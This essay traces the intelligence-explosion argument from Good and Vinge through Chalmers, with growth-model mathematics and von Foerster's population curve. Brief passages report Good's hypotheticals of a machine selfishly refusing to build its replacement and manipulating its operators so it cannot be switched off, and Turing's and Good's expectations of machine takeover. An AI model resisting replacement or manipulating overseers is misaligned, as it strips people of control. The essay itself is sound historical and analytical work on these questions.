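# The intelligence explosion: Good's argument, Vinge's automation of design, and the feedback loops that could drive or limit a runaway

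## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway in which machines design successively more capable machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The term comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician and statistician who broke German naval codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and worked on early computers in Manchester after the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow.

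Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that once an intelligence greater than ours drives progress, it will be much faster and will probably include creating still greater intelligences at ever shorter intervals. He called this change the Singularity. He also saw an earlier stage of this loop in the computer industry, where better hardware requires ever more complex design work. Progress there depends on the automation of design, in which machines and programs take over the work of designing new ones.

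Good's loop starts with a machine that already beats people at every intellectual task. Vinge's can start with a program that does one tedious piece of chip design, provided this leads to a better chip that helps run a better program. Since no ultraintelligent machine exists yet, Vinge's version is easier to check, because we can look at how much design work machines do today.

### Turing and von Neumann

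Turing made a related prediction before either Good or Vinge, in a 1951 talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He had in mind machines that learn and improve with experience.

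The mathematician John von Neumann approached the question through automata, abstract machines that can build other machines. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes his lectures on them from 1948 and 1949. Von Neumann thought that below a certain level of complexity, an automaton can only build things simpler than itself, so each generation is simpler than the last. Above that level, it can build something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". The threshold applies to what a machine can build, and leaves open how clever the product is and how long each generation takes. By 1959, according to the same timeline, Good had combined these ideas and was writing of an "explosion" that would begin when a machine became good enough to design a better one.

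### Feedback and three kinds of growth

A feedback loop is a process whose output changes its own later rate. Some loops dampen change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating as the room warms. Others amplify it. For example, interest added to a savings account makes the next year's interest larger. Good's loop and Vinge's both amplify change, but the outcome depends heavily on how strong the amplification is.

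In linear growth, a quantity rises by the same amount every year, with no feedback. In exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. An account earning 5 percent a year doubles about every 14 years, whether it holds a hundred pounds or a million. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity grows, so the doubling time shrinks. This would happen to an account if the bank doubled its interest rate every time the balance doubled. The strong form of the intelligence explosion requires something similar. Better machines would have to raise the percentage rate of improvement, as well as the total amount of improvement.

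Suppose some measure of machine ability starts at 1 and doubles every two years. It reaches 1,024 after twenty years and about a million after forty. The values become huge, but they remain finite however long the doubling continues.

Now suppose the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and each later doubling half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. This sum never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The tenth finishes about a day and a half before the four years are up, and the twentieth about two minutes before.

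| Years elapsed | Linear | Doubling every two years | Each doubling half as long as the last |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no value |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no value |

For the first two years, an observer with slightly noisy measurements could hardly tell the three columns apart. The last column differs from the middle one because its doubling time shrinks, and it takes several doublings to see that.

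Doubling times don't have to halve to add up to a fixed total. If each doubling in this example took only 10 percent less time than the one before, the total would be twenty years. But doubling times can also shrink forever without adding up to a fixed total. Suppose they are 2 years, then 1, then two thirds of a year, then half a year, so that the tenth doubling takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth takes a hundredth as long. A hundred doublings then take a little over ten years, which is very fast, but the quantity is still finite on every date. Sandberg's survey of growth models, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies this point to Vinge, noting that if new technology shortens the doubling time of technology, the result may be an infinity at a definite date or merely accelerating growth, depending on the exact form of the relation.

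An amplifying loop can also level off. Suppose each improvement makes another possible, but only half as large. The gains are then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, the same kind of sum as before, and the total never exceeds 2. Much of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about whether research is better described by halving gains, which make the process stall, or by halving waiting times, which make it explode. A common middle case is the S-shaped or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Sandberg gives the example of a universe with a limited number of useful facts, where each new one is harder to find than the last.

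He also passes on an opposite warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that machine ability could rise at a constant rate and still seem to leap. People are bad at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, and the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one may be small compared with the full range of ability. A machine could therefore seem equally stupid for decades and then pass through the human range quickly, without any feedback. The sudden appearance of human-level ability would be poor evidence of a runaway.

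### Where a growth model stops applying

Mathematicians call the infinity at the four-year mark a finite-time singularity. No real system can reach it. The thirtieth doubling in the example would have to take about a tenth of a second, and a machine that takes months to build cannot go through a design generation that quickly. Before the four-year mark, some constraint that the model left out will limit the growth. The infinity shows where the model stops applying and is not a prediction that anything will become infinite.

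Discarding the model because infinity is impossible is just as wrong. Sandberg compares it with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain singularities that mark their limits but work very well elsewhere. He would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present, and treat its infinity as a likely sign of a change of regime.

One such date passed on 13 November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, covering nearly two thousand years, and announced in the journal *Science* that it reached infinity on that day. To explain the idea, Hart (2026), in *News just in*, compares people with bacteria, which double every few hours for as long as warmth and food last. People can also think, and on von Foerster's hypothesis a larger population that communicates and cooperates is better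 at improving its living conditions. It therefore grows at a higher percentage rate and takes less and less time to double.

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates how fast the population's doubling time shrinks under the formula. It was about thirty years in 1960, and the formula cuts it to five years by 2016 and half a year by the end of 2025. Each figure is roughly half the time then left before the final date, as in the four-year example. A year before that date, the formula gives about 180 billion people, while the real number is a little over 8 billion.

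The curve's projections nevertheless stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. In the same article, the population biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit itself had a margin of five and a half years either way. He says the curve failed to account for people choosing to have fewer children. The population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk points out. The loop was therefore already weakening some thirty years before anyone watching only the totals would have seen them fall clearly short of the curve.

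Von Foerster would probably not have been surprised. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the 1960 paper as tongue-in-cheek and stresses its closing discussion of a "people-stat", a damping loop that would hold population within bounds. The paper thus described both a runaway and the kind of mechanism that could stop it, but its fitted equation included only the runaway.

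### What "singularity" means

The mathematical meaning of "singularity" has caused much confusion about Vinge's use of the word. Some critics assume that a technological singularity must involve a literal infinity and dismiss it as unphysical. But infinite progress is only one of nine meanings Sandberg counts in the literature, and few people, if any, find it plausible. He sorts the field into three main groups.

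*Accelerating change* means that technology, and the economy and society with it, grows exponentially or faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. The evidence is historical. Sandberg reports an analysis by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that world output over two million years fits a short series of exponential eras, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The growth rate was roughly steady within each era and jumped between eras.

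A *prediction horizon* is a date beyond which present knowledge no longer allows useful forecasts. Vinge describes the singularity in this sense, as "a point where our models must be discarded". The term concerns what people can foresee and does not imply any particular rate of growth.

An *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop: smarter systems make still smarter systems.

The oldest well-known use of "singularity" in this setting fits two of these groups. In a tribute published in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people's lives could no longer go on in their familiar form. The first half of the remark is about acceleration and the second is about a horizon. In mathematics, an essential singularity is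 a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. That suits the horizon better than runaway growth, though nobody knows how literally von Neumann meant it. Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity.

The three ideas don't have to be true together. Technology could accelerate for another century without any machine matching a person, and a single invention could make the future impossible to predict without any feedback loop. An intelligence explosion could also begin in one laboratory after decades of unremarkable growth, so Sandberg doubts that long-run data on population, output or inventions can either support or refute it. His doubt is a problem for anyone who argues from Kurzweil's curves to Good's conclusion. In his survey, Sandberg found plenty of growth models with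 runaway solutions but hardly any account of how an intelligence explosion would actually proceed.

Even among people who agree that they mean Good's loop, it remains open whether the loop would happen inside one small group or across the whole economy, and whether it would take days or decades. Writers on AI discuss the question of speed under the name "takeoff", which means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

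This report covers the intelligence explosion and the one part of accelerating change that contributes to it, which is technology that speeds up the making of better technology. Vinge's automation of design is the clearest case, and unlike the explosion itself, it has a record going back decades.

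## Good's argument, from 1962 to 1965

### The 1962 essay

Good described the whole feedback loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), three years before the paper that made it famous. The short essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. Computers at the time could play draughts and prove simple theorems in geometry, and Good asked what it would take to get from there to a machine as intelligent as a person.

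Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal that cannot play draughts at all. He reasoned that evolution needed billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors have been human for only about a million of them. By latent intelligence he seems to mean the capacity to learn, since he compares training such a machine to bringing up a baby, at first by demonstration and reinforcement and later by conversation.

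Progress beyond a machine with a lizard's intelligence would be quick. For many times the money, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The economy matters as much as the size, because if each machine designs a successor that costs less for the same ability, a fixed budget buys more ability in every round.

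The prices are the weakest part of the argument. Newton's brain presumably differed little from other people's in size or materials, so a genius could plausibly cost little more to make than an ordinary person. But engineers who had built an ordinary mind would still have to find out which small change would produce a Newton, and the essay doesn't suggest how.

Good expected science to develop explosively once the machine was designing its successor. He thought medicine would leap ahead from one month to the next, and that people might come to play only a minor part in research. In a note he explains that by "explosive" he means far faster than ever before in any science. This is a weaker claim than many later readers have taken from him, because it doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. A science that jumped to ten times its old pace and stayed there would fit his definition. *Against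 the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical critique, distinguishes accelerating growth in intelligence from the break in human history it is supposed to cause. Good's 1962 definition covers something like the break, without the acceleration.

The same note refers to an even earlier remark, in Good's *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951). There he guessed that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior if it could do its own programming. That threshold was too low, at least on a loose reading of "its own programming", because programs that write programs are now common and no machine surpasses people at everything. By 1962 he had raised the requirement to an educated machine that understands how it works and can improve on the design.

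Good recognizes that a machine able to design a better one might selfishly refuse to design its own replacement. His solution is to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That works as long as improvement means growth, but a thorough redesign might leave so little of the old machine that it would have the same reason to refuse. Good also considers the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He replies that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain.

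He expected the machines to work together better than human committees do, because they would not have to communicate through speech, which is slow. If they were linked tightly enough, whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he suggested cheerfully, the two machines could meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves.

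### Good's doubts and his price

The essay also describes a future in which machine intelligence has a ceiling and the explosion never comes. Machines would then be "fantastically useful" for information retrieval and other work that needs a huge memory but only modest intelligence. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry quickly, but without much inspiration. The main hope of explosive progress would then lie with specially bred men and women. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses worked on the problem.

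A note on brain size raises a more serious problem for the loop. Good wonders whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, would be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. Such a brain might be "mentally unbalanced", which would explain why genius seems close to madness and why people are not much cleverer than they are. He prefers to explain the first by the bad treatment that geniuses and madmen often suffer when young, and the second by the fact that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy. These explanations are reasonable, and top-heaviness would not limit a machine. But the loop depends on asking the machine for a larger machine, so if organisation does get harder with size, it would get harder as the loop proceeds. In another note he reports a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial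 neural networks with too few components may be very misleading, much as small models can mislead mechanical engineers.

An editor added a different worry at the end of the essay. Some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the general point is sound. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a science proportionally if something else is holding it back.

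Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million with a range from $50 million to $5 billion, as quoted in a review of old AI forecasts by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016). He based this estimate on the human cerebral cortex, which he thought had about 10 billion neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites each (the branches through which a neuron receives signals). That makes a trillion dendrites, so $500 million works out at a twentieth of a cent per dendrite. He then said the estimate might be too high, because future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron.

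### The 1965 paper

Good gave the talks behind *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in October 1962 and January 1963, finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to his note on the paper's history, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, traces the paper's origin to Good's work on neural networks. IBM had asked Good to evaluate the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine, and he came away thinking that such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

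The paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat connects this to the Cold War and to Bletchley Park, where Good had seen machines help defeat a mortal threat. On this reading, Good thought that people faced more dangerous problems than they could solve, and needed better thinkers.

Good's definition requires the machine to far outdo "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every mathematician but was hopeless at politics would not qualify. His argument uses only one of these activities, the design of machines. A machine that was superhuman at design and mediocre at everything else could start the same loop, so the definition makes his forecast harder to fulfil than his argument requires.

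The definition also compares the machine with "any man", which leaves out laboratories, companies and the scientific community. No single person designs a modern computer, so a machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still design worse machines than the thousands of people who produced it. Good had a possible answer in the 1962 essay, where many machines join up and act as one, but he would then have to show that a group of machines outperforms a group of people.

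Good then says that people will never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers usually leave out this proviso. Barrat takes it as evidence that Good saw the danger from the start and did not expect people to work out control for themselves. It is an odd safeguard, since a machine that willingly explains how to control it is already fairly well under control. The proviso affects how much we benefit from the explosion but not whether it happens, because a machine that isn't docile can design its successors just as well.

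Good also answered an objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He said Bowden's remark showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

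Good's figure of double the cost is a guess about how ability rises with spending, like the small percentage that separates the baby from the baby Newton in 1962. If the true figure were a thousand times the cost, Bowden's objection would stand for much longer. Good's better point is that Bowden counted only the cost of the first machine and left out what its descendants might do.

Good reasoned that computers' basic pulses would probably be about a million times faster than the brain's, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still probably have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once. He expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. He proposed to explain its behaviour partly through a "subassembly" theory, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that the brain works through assemblies of cells. He did not try to describe what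 would come afterwards, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and he did not think he could guess what principles they would use.

### The argument in steps

Good's famous paragraph is only a few sentences long, and it helps to write out the steps.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. This machine will be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
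3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine will be able to design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, that includes machines better than itself.
5. The same will hold for the machine it designs, and for every machine after that.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Apart from the problem of individuals and organisations, the reasoning is good as far as the second machine, but repeating the loop requires an extra premise. The second machine surpasses people, so it can design better machines than people can, but the first machine could already do that. For the third machine to be better than the second, the second must be a better *designer* than the first. Good's definition doesn't guarantee this, because it only compares machines with people. The argument also needs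 the premise that a cleverer machine is a better designer, which most people would grant is probably true.

Even with that premise, "each machine can design a better one" leaves open how much better and how soon. In every case in the table below, the first generation brings a 10 percent gain and takes one year, and each machine designs a better successor.

| Gain in each generation | Time for each generation | Result |
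|--|--|--|
| Always 10 percent | Each 10 percent shorter than the last | 100 times the starting ability in just under 10 years |
| Always 10 percent | Always one year | 100 times in 49 years |
| Always 10 percent | Each 10 percent longer than the last | 100 times in about 1,000 years |
| 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on | Any | Never more than about 21 percent above the start |

The third row is the most surprising, because the machines improve by the same percentage in every generation, yet ability rises in a straight line over time, by a tenth of the starting level each year. This happens because the generations lengthen as fast as ability grows. Neither this row nor the fourth shows an explosion. Good's argument for a runaway depends on steps that do not shrink, at intervals that do not lengthen, and his paragraph supports neither assumption. Yudkowsky later restated the paragraph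 as a problem about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to make itself smarter.

If the first machine is ultraintelligent, the last part of Good's conclusion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, is true by definition on every row, so only the explosion needs an argument.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

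The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, supplied the missing premise. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers replaces Good's single threshold with three. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

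1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on the early dates that Good and others gave. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which has a narrow meaning explained below.

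For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that if unthinking evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to do it faster. Good's lizard argument also relies on evolution, and it faces the same objection that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised against Chalmers. Even if intelligence evolves extremely rarely, we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved, so our existence is weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

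The second premise rests on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible. Biological reproduction is not, at least without new technology. This gives a better reply to Bowden than Good's own, because the usual method of making human brains is cheap but keeps producing ordinary ones. Brain simulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original, though people could run it faster or experiment on it.

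The third premise introduces Good's loop. Here δ is the ratio of the first AI+'s intelligence to its maker's. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is δ times as intelligent as its maker, the best machine it can design is at least δ times as intelligent as the best its maker could design. After *n* generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times its starting level. With δ at 1.1, this is the steady 10 percent case in the table, and 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. The thesis only has to hold for some class of systems over enough generations to reach AI++, and Chalmers suggests a hundred generations as an example.

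The thesis covers the size of the steps but not how long they take. For that, Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains, so each step after the first should be quicker. He distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster processors speed up the designers of the next processors. Either could happen without the other. Together they give his most extreme case, where each machine takes two years of its own working time to produce another that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. This is the four-year infinity from the previous section, and Chalmers immediately adds that physics would stop it at some point.

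Whether gains are "proportionate" depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, somebody could find a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He asks for a measure that fits our intuitive sense of how far apart two minds are, but nobody has one that extends from people to machines a hundred times as able. He also suggests replacing general intelligence with a narrower ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, since better programmers might write systems that program better still. People would then care whether other abilities, in science for instance, rise along with it. This version is less ambitious than Good's and much easier to test.

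Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Turing was not very different from an average human, yet he designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. The comparison is striking, but it is weak support for a law because it involves two designers facing the same problems. In the loop, each designer starts where the last one left off, and the easier improvements may already be gone. A later section covers evidence from real research on whether improvements get harder to find.

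The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as at least δ, so the steps cannot shrink in that way. He is right about the logic, but the objection still applies to the assumption that machines will keep making steps that large. Chalmers acknowledges this. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

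His reply also includes a parody that a teacher in the audience at Berkeley suggested to him. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects one. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the human brain limits how far the process can go. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot establish an explosion. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to believe that machine design has more room to improve than teaching and that its gains carry over better from one generation to the next.

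### What could stop it

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two groups. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters, which include Good's selfish machine, arise when people or machines don't want to create a successor, or when somebody prevents it through law, finance or military force.

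Diminishing returns are not on this list. Chalmers classes them as a structural obstacle, because machines that can no longer find large improvements lack the ability itself. So his conclusion that AI++ will come "absent defeaters" already assumes that returns do not diminish too fast. He names two other structural obstacles. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, as with Good's ceiling, or humans may not be clever enough to start the loop. He thinks both unlikely, since it would be a coincidence if evolution had recently nearly reached the maximum. There may also be correlation obstacles, where some ability explodes but the abilities people care about don't grow with it.

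Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thought that if an explosion failed to happen, motivation was the more likely reason. He also observed that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. He concluded that the case for an explosion holds up at first sight, but that there is no proof that the obstacles are absent.

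### How the forecasts fared

No machine of the kind Good described appeared in 1978. In the 1965 paper he had moved to a longer and more careful forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but this was also wrong. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected such a machine within a few decades.

These failures count against his first step, that people would soon know how to build such a machine, but have little bearing on what would follow if people did. Chalmers drew a similar lesson in 2010 from the long record of over-optimism in AI. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

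Some of Good's other guesses were much better than his dates. The most capable AI systems today are, as he guessed, large artificial neural networks running on highly parallel hardware. In 1962 he also predicted that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if, and only if, nearly perfect machine translation became possible. The two abilities arrived together in large language models, which translate and write code on request. Engineers built these models without first building anything like a lizard, so the order in which abilities evolved was a poor guide to the order in which people would build them.

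### Good's change of mind about survival

Good never thought a happy outcome was certain. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the 1970 paper, he called for an association to deal with the dangers and doubted that people could simply switch off the power. lukeprog quotes his reasons. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots.

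By 1998 Good had become much gloomier. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend of some thirty years, later gave a copy to Barrat, who was researching his book. In it Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which said that survival depended on the early construction of the machine, and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called human beings lemmings.

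The passage is a few lines from a playful, unpublished note, and Good wrote only that he "suspects" this. In the part Barrat quotes, Good expresses no doubt that the machines will come or that they will outstrip us, although Pendleton remembered the note as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion. Good had changed his mind about what the machines would mean for people, and about rivalry between nations. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit to settle that rivalry between themselves.

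## Vinge's argument that automated design drives progress in computing

Good's argument begins after an ultraintelligent machine has been built, and he could only guess how that would happen. Vinge thought steady improvement in computers might produce such a machine, but he expected that improvement to continue only as long as machines took over more of the design work. He made these points separately in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and other people later combined them into a feedback loop.

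Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, and NASA published it that year in the proceedings, *Vision-21*. To show how the idea had spread since the 1960s, he cites his own story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) and a short piece he wrote for *Omni* in 1983, along with works by others. He also cites the story as an example of science fiction's old dream of linking brains directly to computers.

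### What the essay says about design

The essay lists four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge counts this variety as a reason for confidence. But he also says that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and he adds in notes from 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (2013), that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would be held back, so the variety is a weaker reason for confidence than it seems.

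Vinge explains what he thought machines would contribute to further progress in two passages. One discusses the programs people already had for symbolic mathematics and for computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM), which released them from most low-level drudgery. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to an ever smaller elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. He offers this as a possible sign that the Singularity was approaching, but does not say that the tools speed up the making of better tools.

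The other passage is about simulation. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by whether the animals with it survive. Vinge says that in this case the world acts as its own simulator. People can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would change the world as radically as the step from the lower animals to people had. Chip design is a good example, because an engineer can test a circuit in software without waiting for a factory to make it.

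This comparison assumes that something besides speed will improve. The step from animals to people brought new kinds of thought as well as speed, but faster simulation by itself brings only speed. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a higher kind. To explain the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

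### If the hardware curves level off

Vinge makes his main claim about design while imagining a future without a Singularity. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Most participants agreed that a machine could have a mind, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. The majority accepted the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak.

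Vinge wrote that the Singularity might never happen if this last group was right, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to doubt that machines could think. In the NASA text, he predicts that hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work" behind the trend. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, drops the word "complexity" and refers to the design work needed for further improvements. In both versions, people would have some very powerful computers but no way to improve them further. They would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

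It is odd at first that the power of a neuron should affect the future of computer chips. If computers double in power every two years, they close a gap of a thousand in about 20 years and a gap of ten billion in about 66. The most pessimistic estimate at the workshop would therefore have delayed a match with the brain until the late 2050s, but it would not have prevented one. To prevent it, the hardware trend itself has to stop, and this is where Vinge needs his claim about design. The argument seems to be:

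1. Better hardware is more complex and takes more work to design.
2. People cannot keep up with this work unless machines do a growing share of it.
3. Sooner or later, machines can take over more of the work only if they are about as intelligent as people.
4. So hardware will either help to produce such machines or level off.

Vinge's text states the second step and strongly implies the first. The third is a reconstruction, and it is the most doubtful. A program can arrange millions of components on a chip without any broader understanding, and such narrow programs might keep improving hardware until it reached a physical limit, without either outcome in step 4.

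Vinge said that if no Singularity were coming, hardware improvement would begin to level off by the early 2000s. Hardware kept improving after that without any superhuman machine. It is more reasonable to conclude that people and narrow tools could handle more complexity than he expected than to treat the improvement as proof that a Singularity is coming, as his claim strictly implies.

Vinge repeated the claim in a broader form in 1998. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had considered a future with nanotechnology that could build things to atomic precision, but with no superintelligence. Bostrom expected very fast progress by the standards of the time but no Singularity, because complex machines would still be extremely hard to design. Vinge agreed that there would be no Singularity, but he thought the tools and the design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level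 off.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, seeing no reason why the limits of individual people should halt progress, because groups already understand and manage systems that no single member could. This is a good objection to the second step, since a company can hire more engineers as well as buy better tools. But hiring can't replace automation for long if the work grows exponentially. If the work doubled with every generation of chips and tools never improved, a team of 100 engineers would have to grow to about 100,000 after ten generations and more than three million after fifteen.

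### From automated design to a feedback loop

In a 1998 email discussion of Vinge's essay, Damien Sullivan described a loop in chip design. He pointed out that programs already helped to lay out chips and to simulate them before anyone built them. An engineer could use one chip to design a faster one, which would help to design one faster still. He doubted that people could have designed the chips of the time without the earlier ones, at least not in two years. But he saw no reason why this loop should be explosive rather than merely exponential.

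Sandberg later gave a more ambitious version and credited it to Vinge. It holds that automation of design already influences technological progress, especially in computing, and that this creates strong incentives to automate design further. The argument goes that this strong feedback loop eventually produces an intelligence explosion through AI, intelligence amplification or distributed intelligence. Intelligence amplification (IA) is Vinge's term for making people effectively more intelligent, and distributed intelligence is problem-solving by a network that exceeds what any member can do alone.

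In Sullivan's loop, better chips run better design programs. Sandberg adds an important economic incentive, which is that success at automating one task gives companies a reason to pay for automating the next. He may have had in mind Vinge's remark that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage. But incentives don't guarantee success, because if Vinge's hardware curves leveled off, companies would have as much reason as ever to automate design and would fail because nobody knew how.

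Sandberg's last step is the least certain. A loop that improves chips and design programs does not obviously produce a mind, or a network that thinks better than its members. Vinge gives no equations, though Moravec later wrote some based on Vinge's ideas.

Hanson raised a simpler objection in 1998. For decades, computers had made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He attributed this to design tasks becoming harder as engineers became more capable.

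This is compatible with Vinge's claim that hardware depends on automation. Suppose each generation of chips takes twice as much design work as the last, the team stays the same size, and the first generation takes two years.
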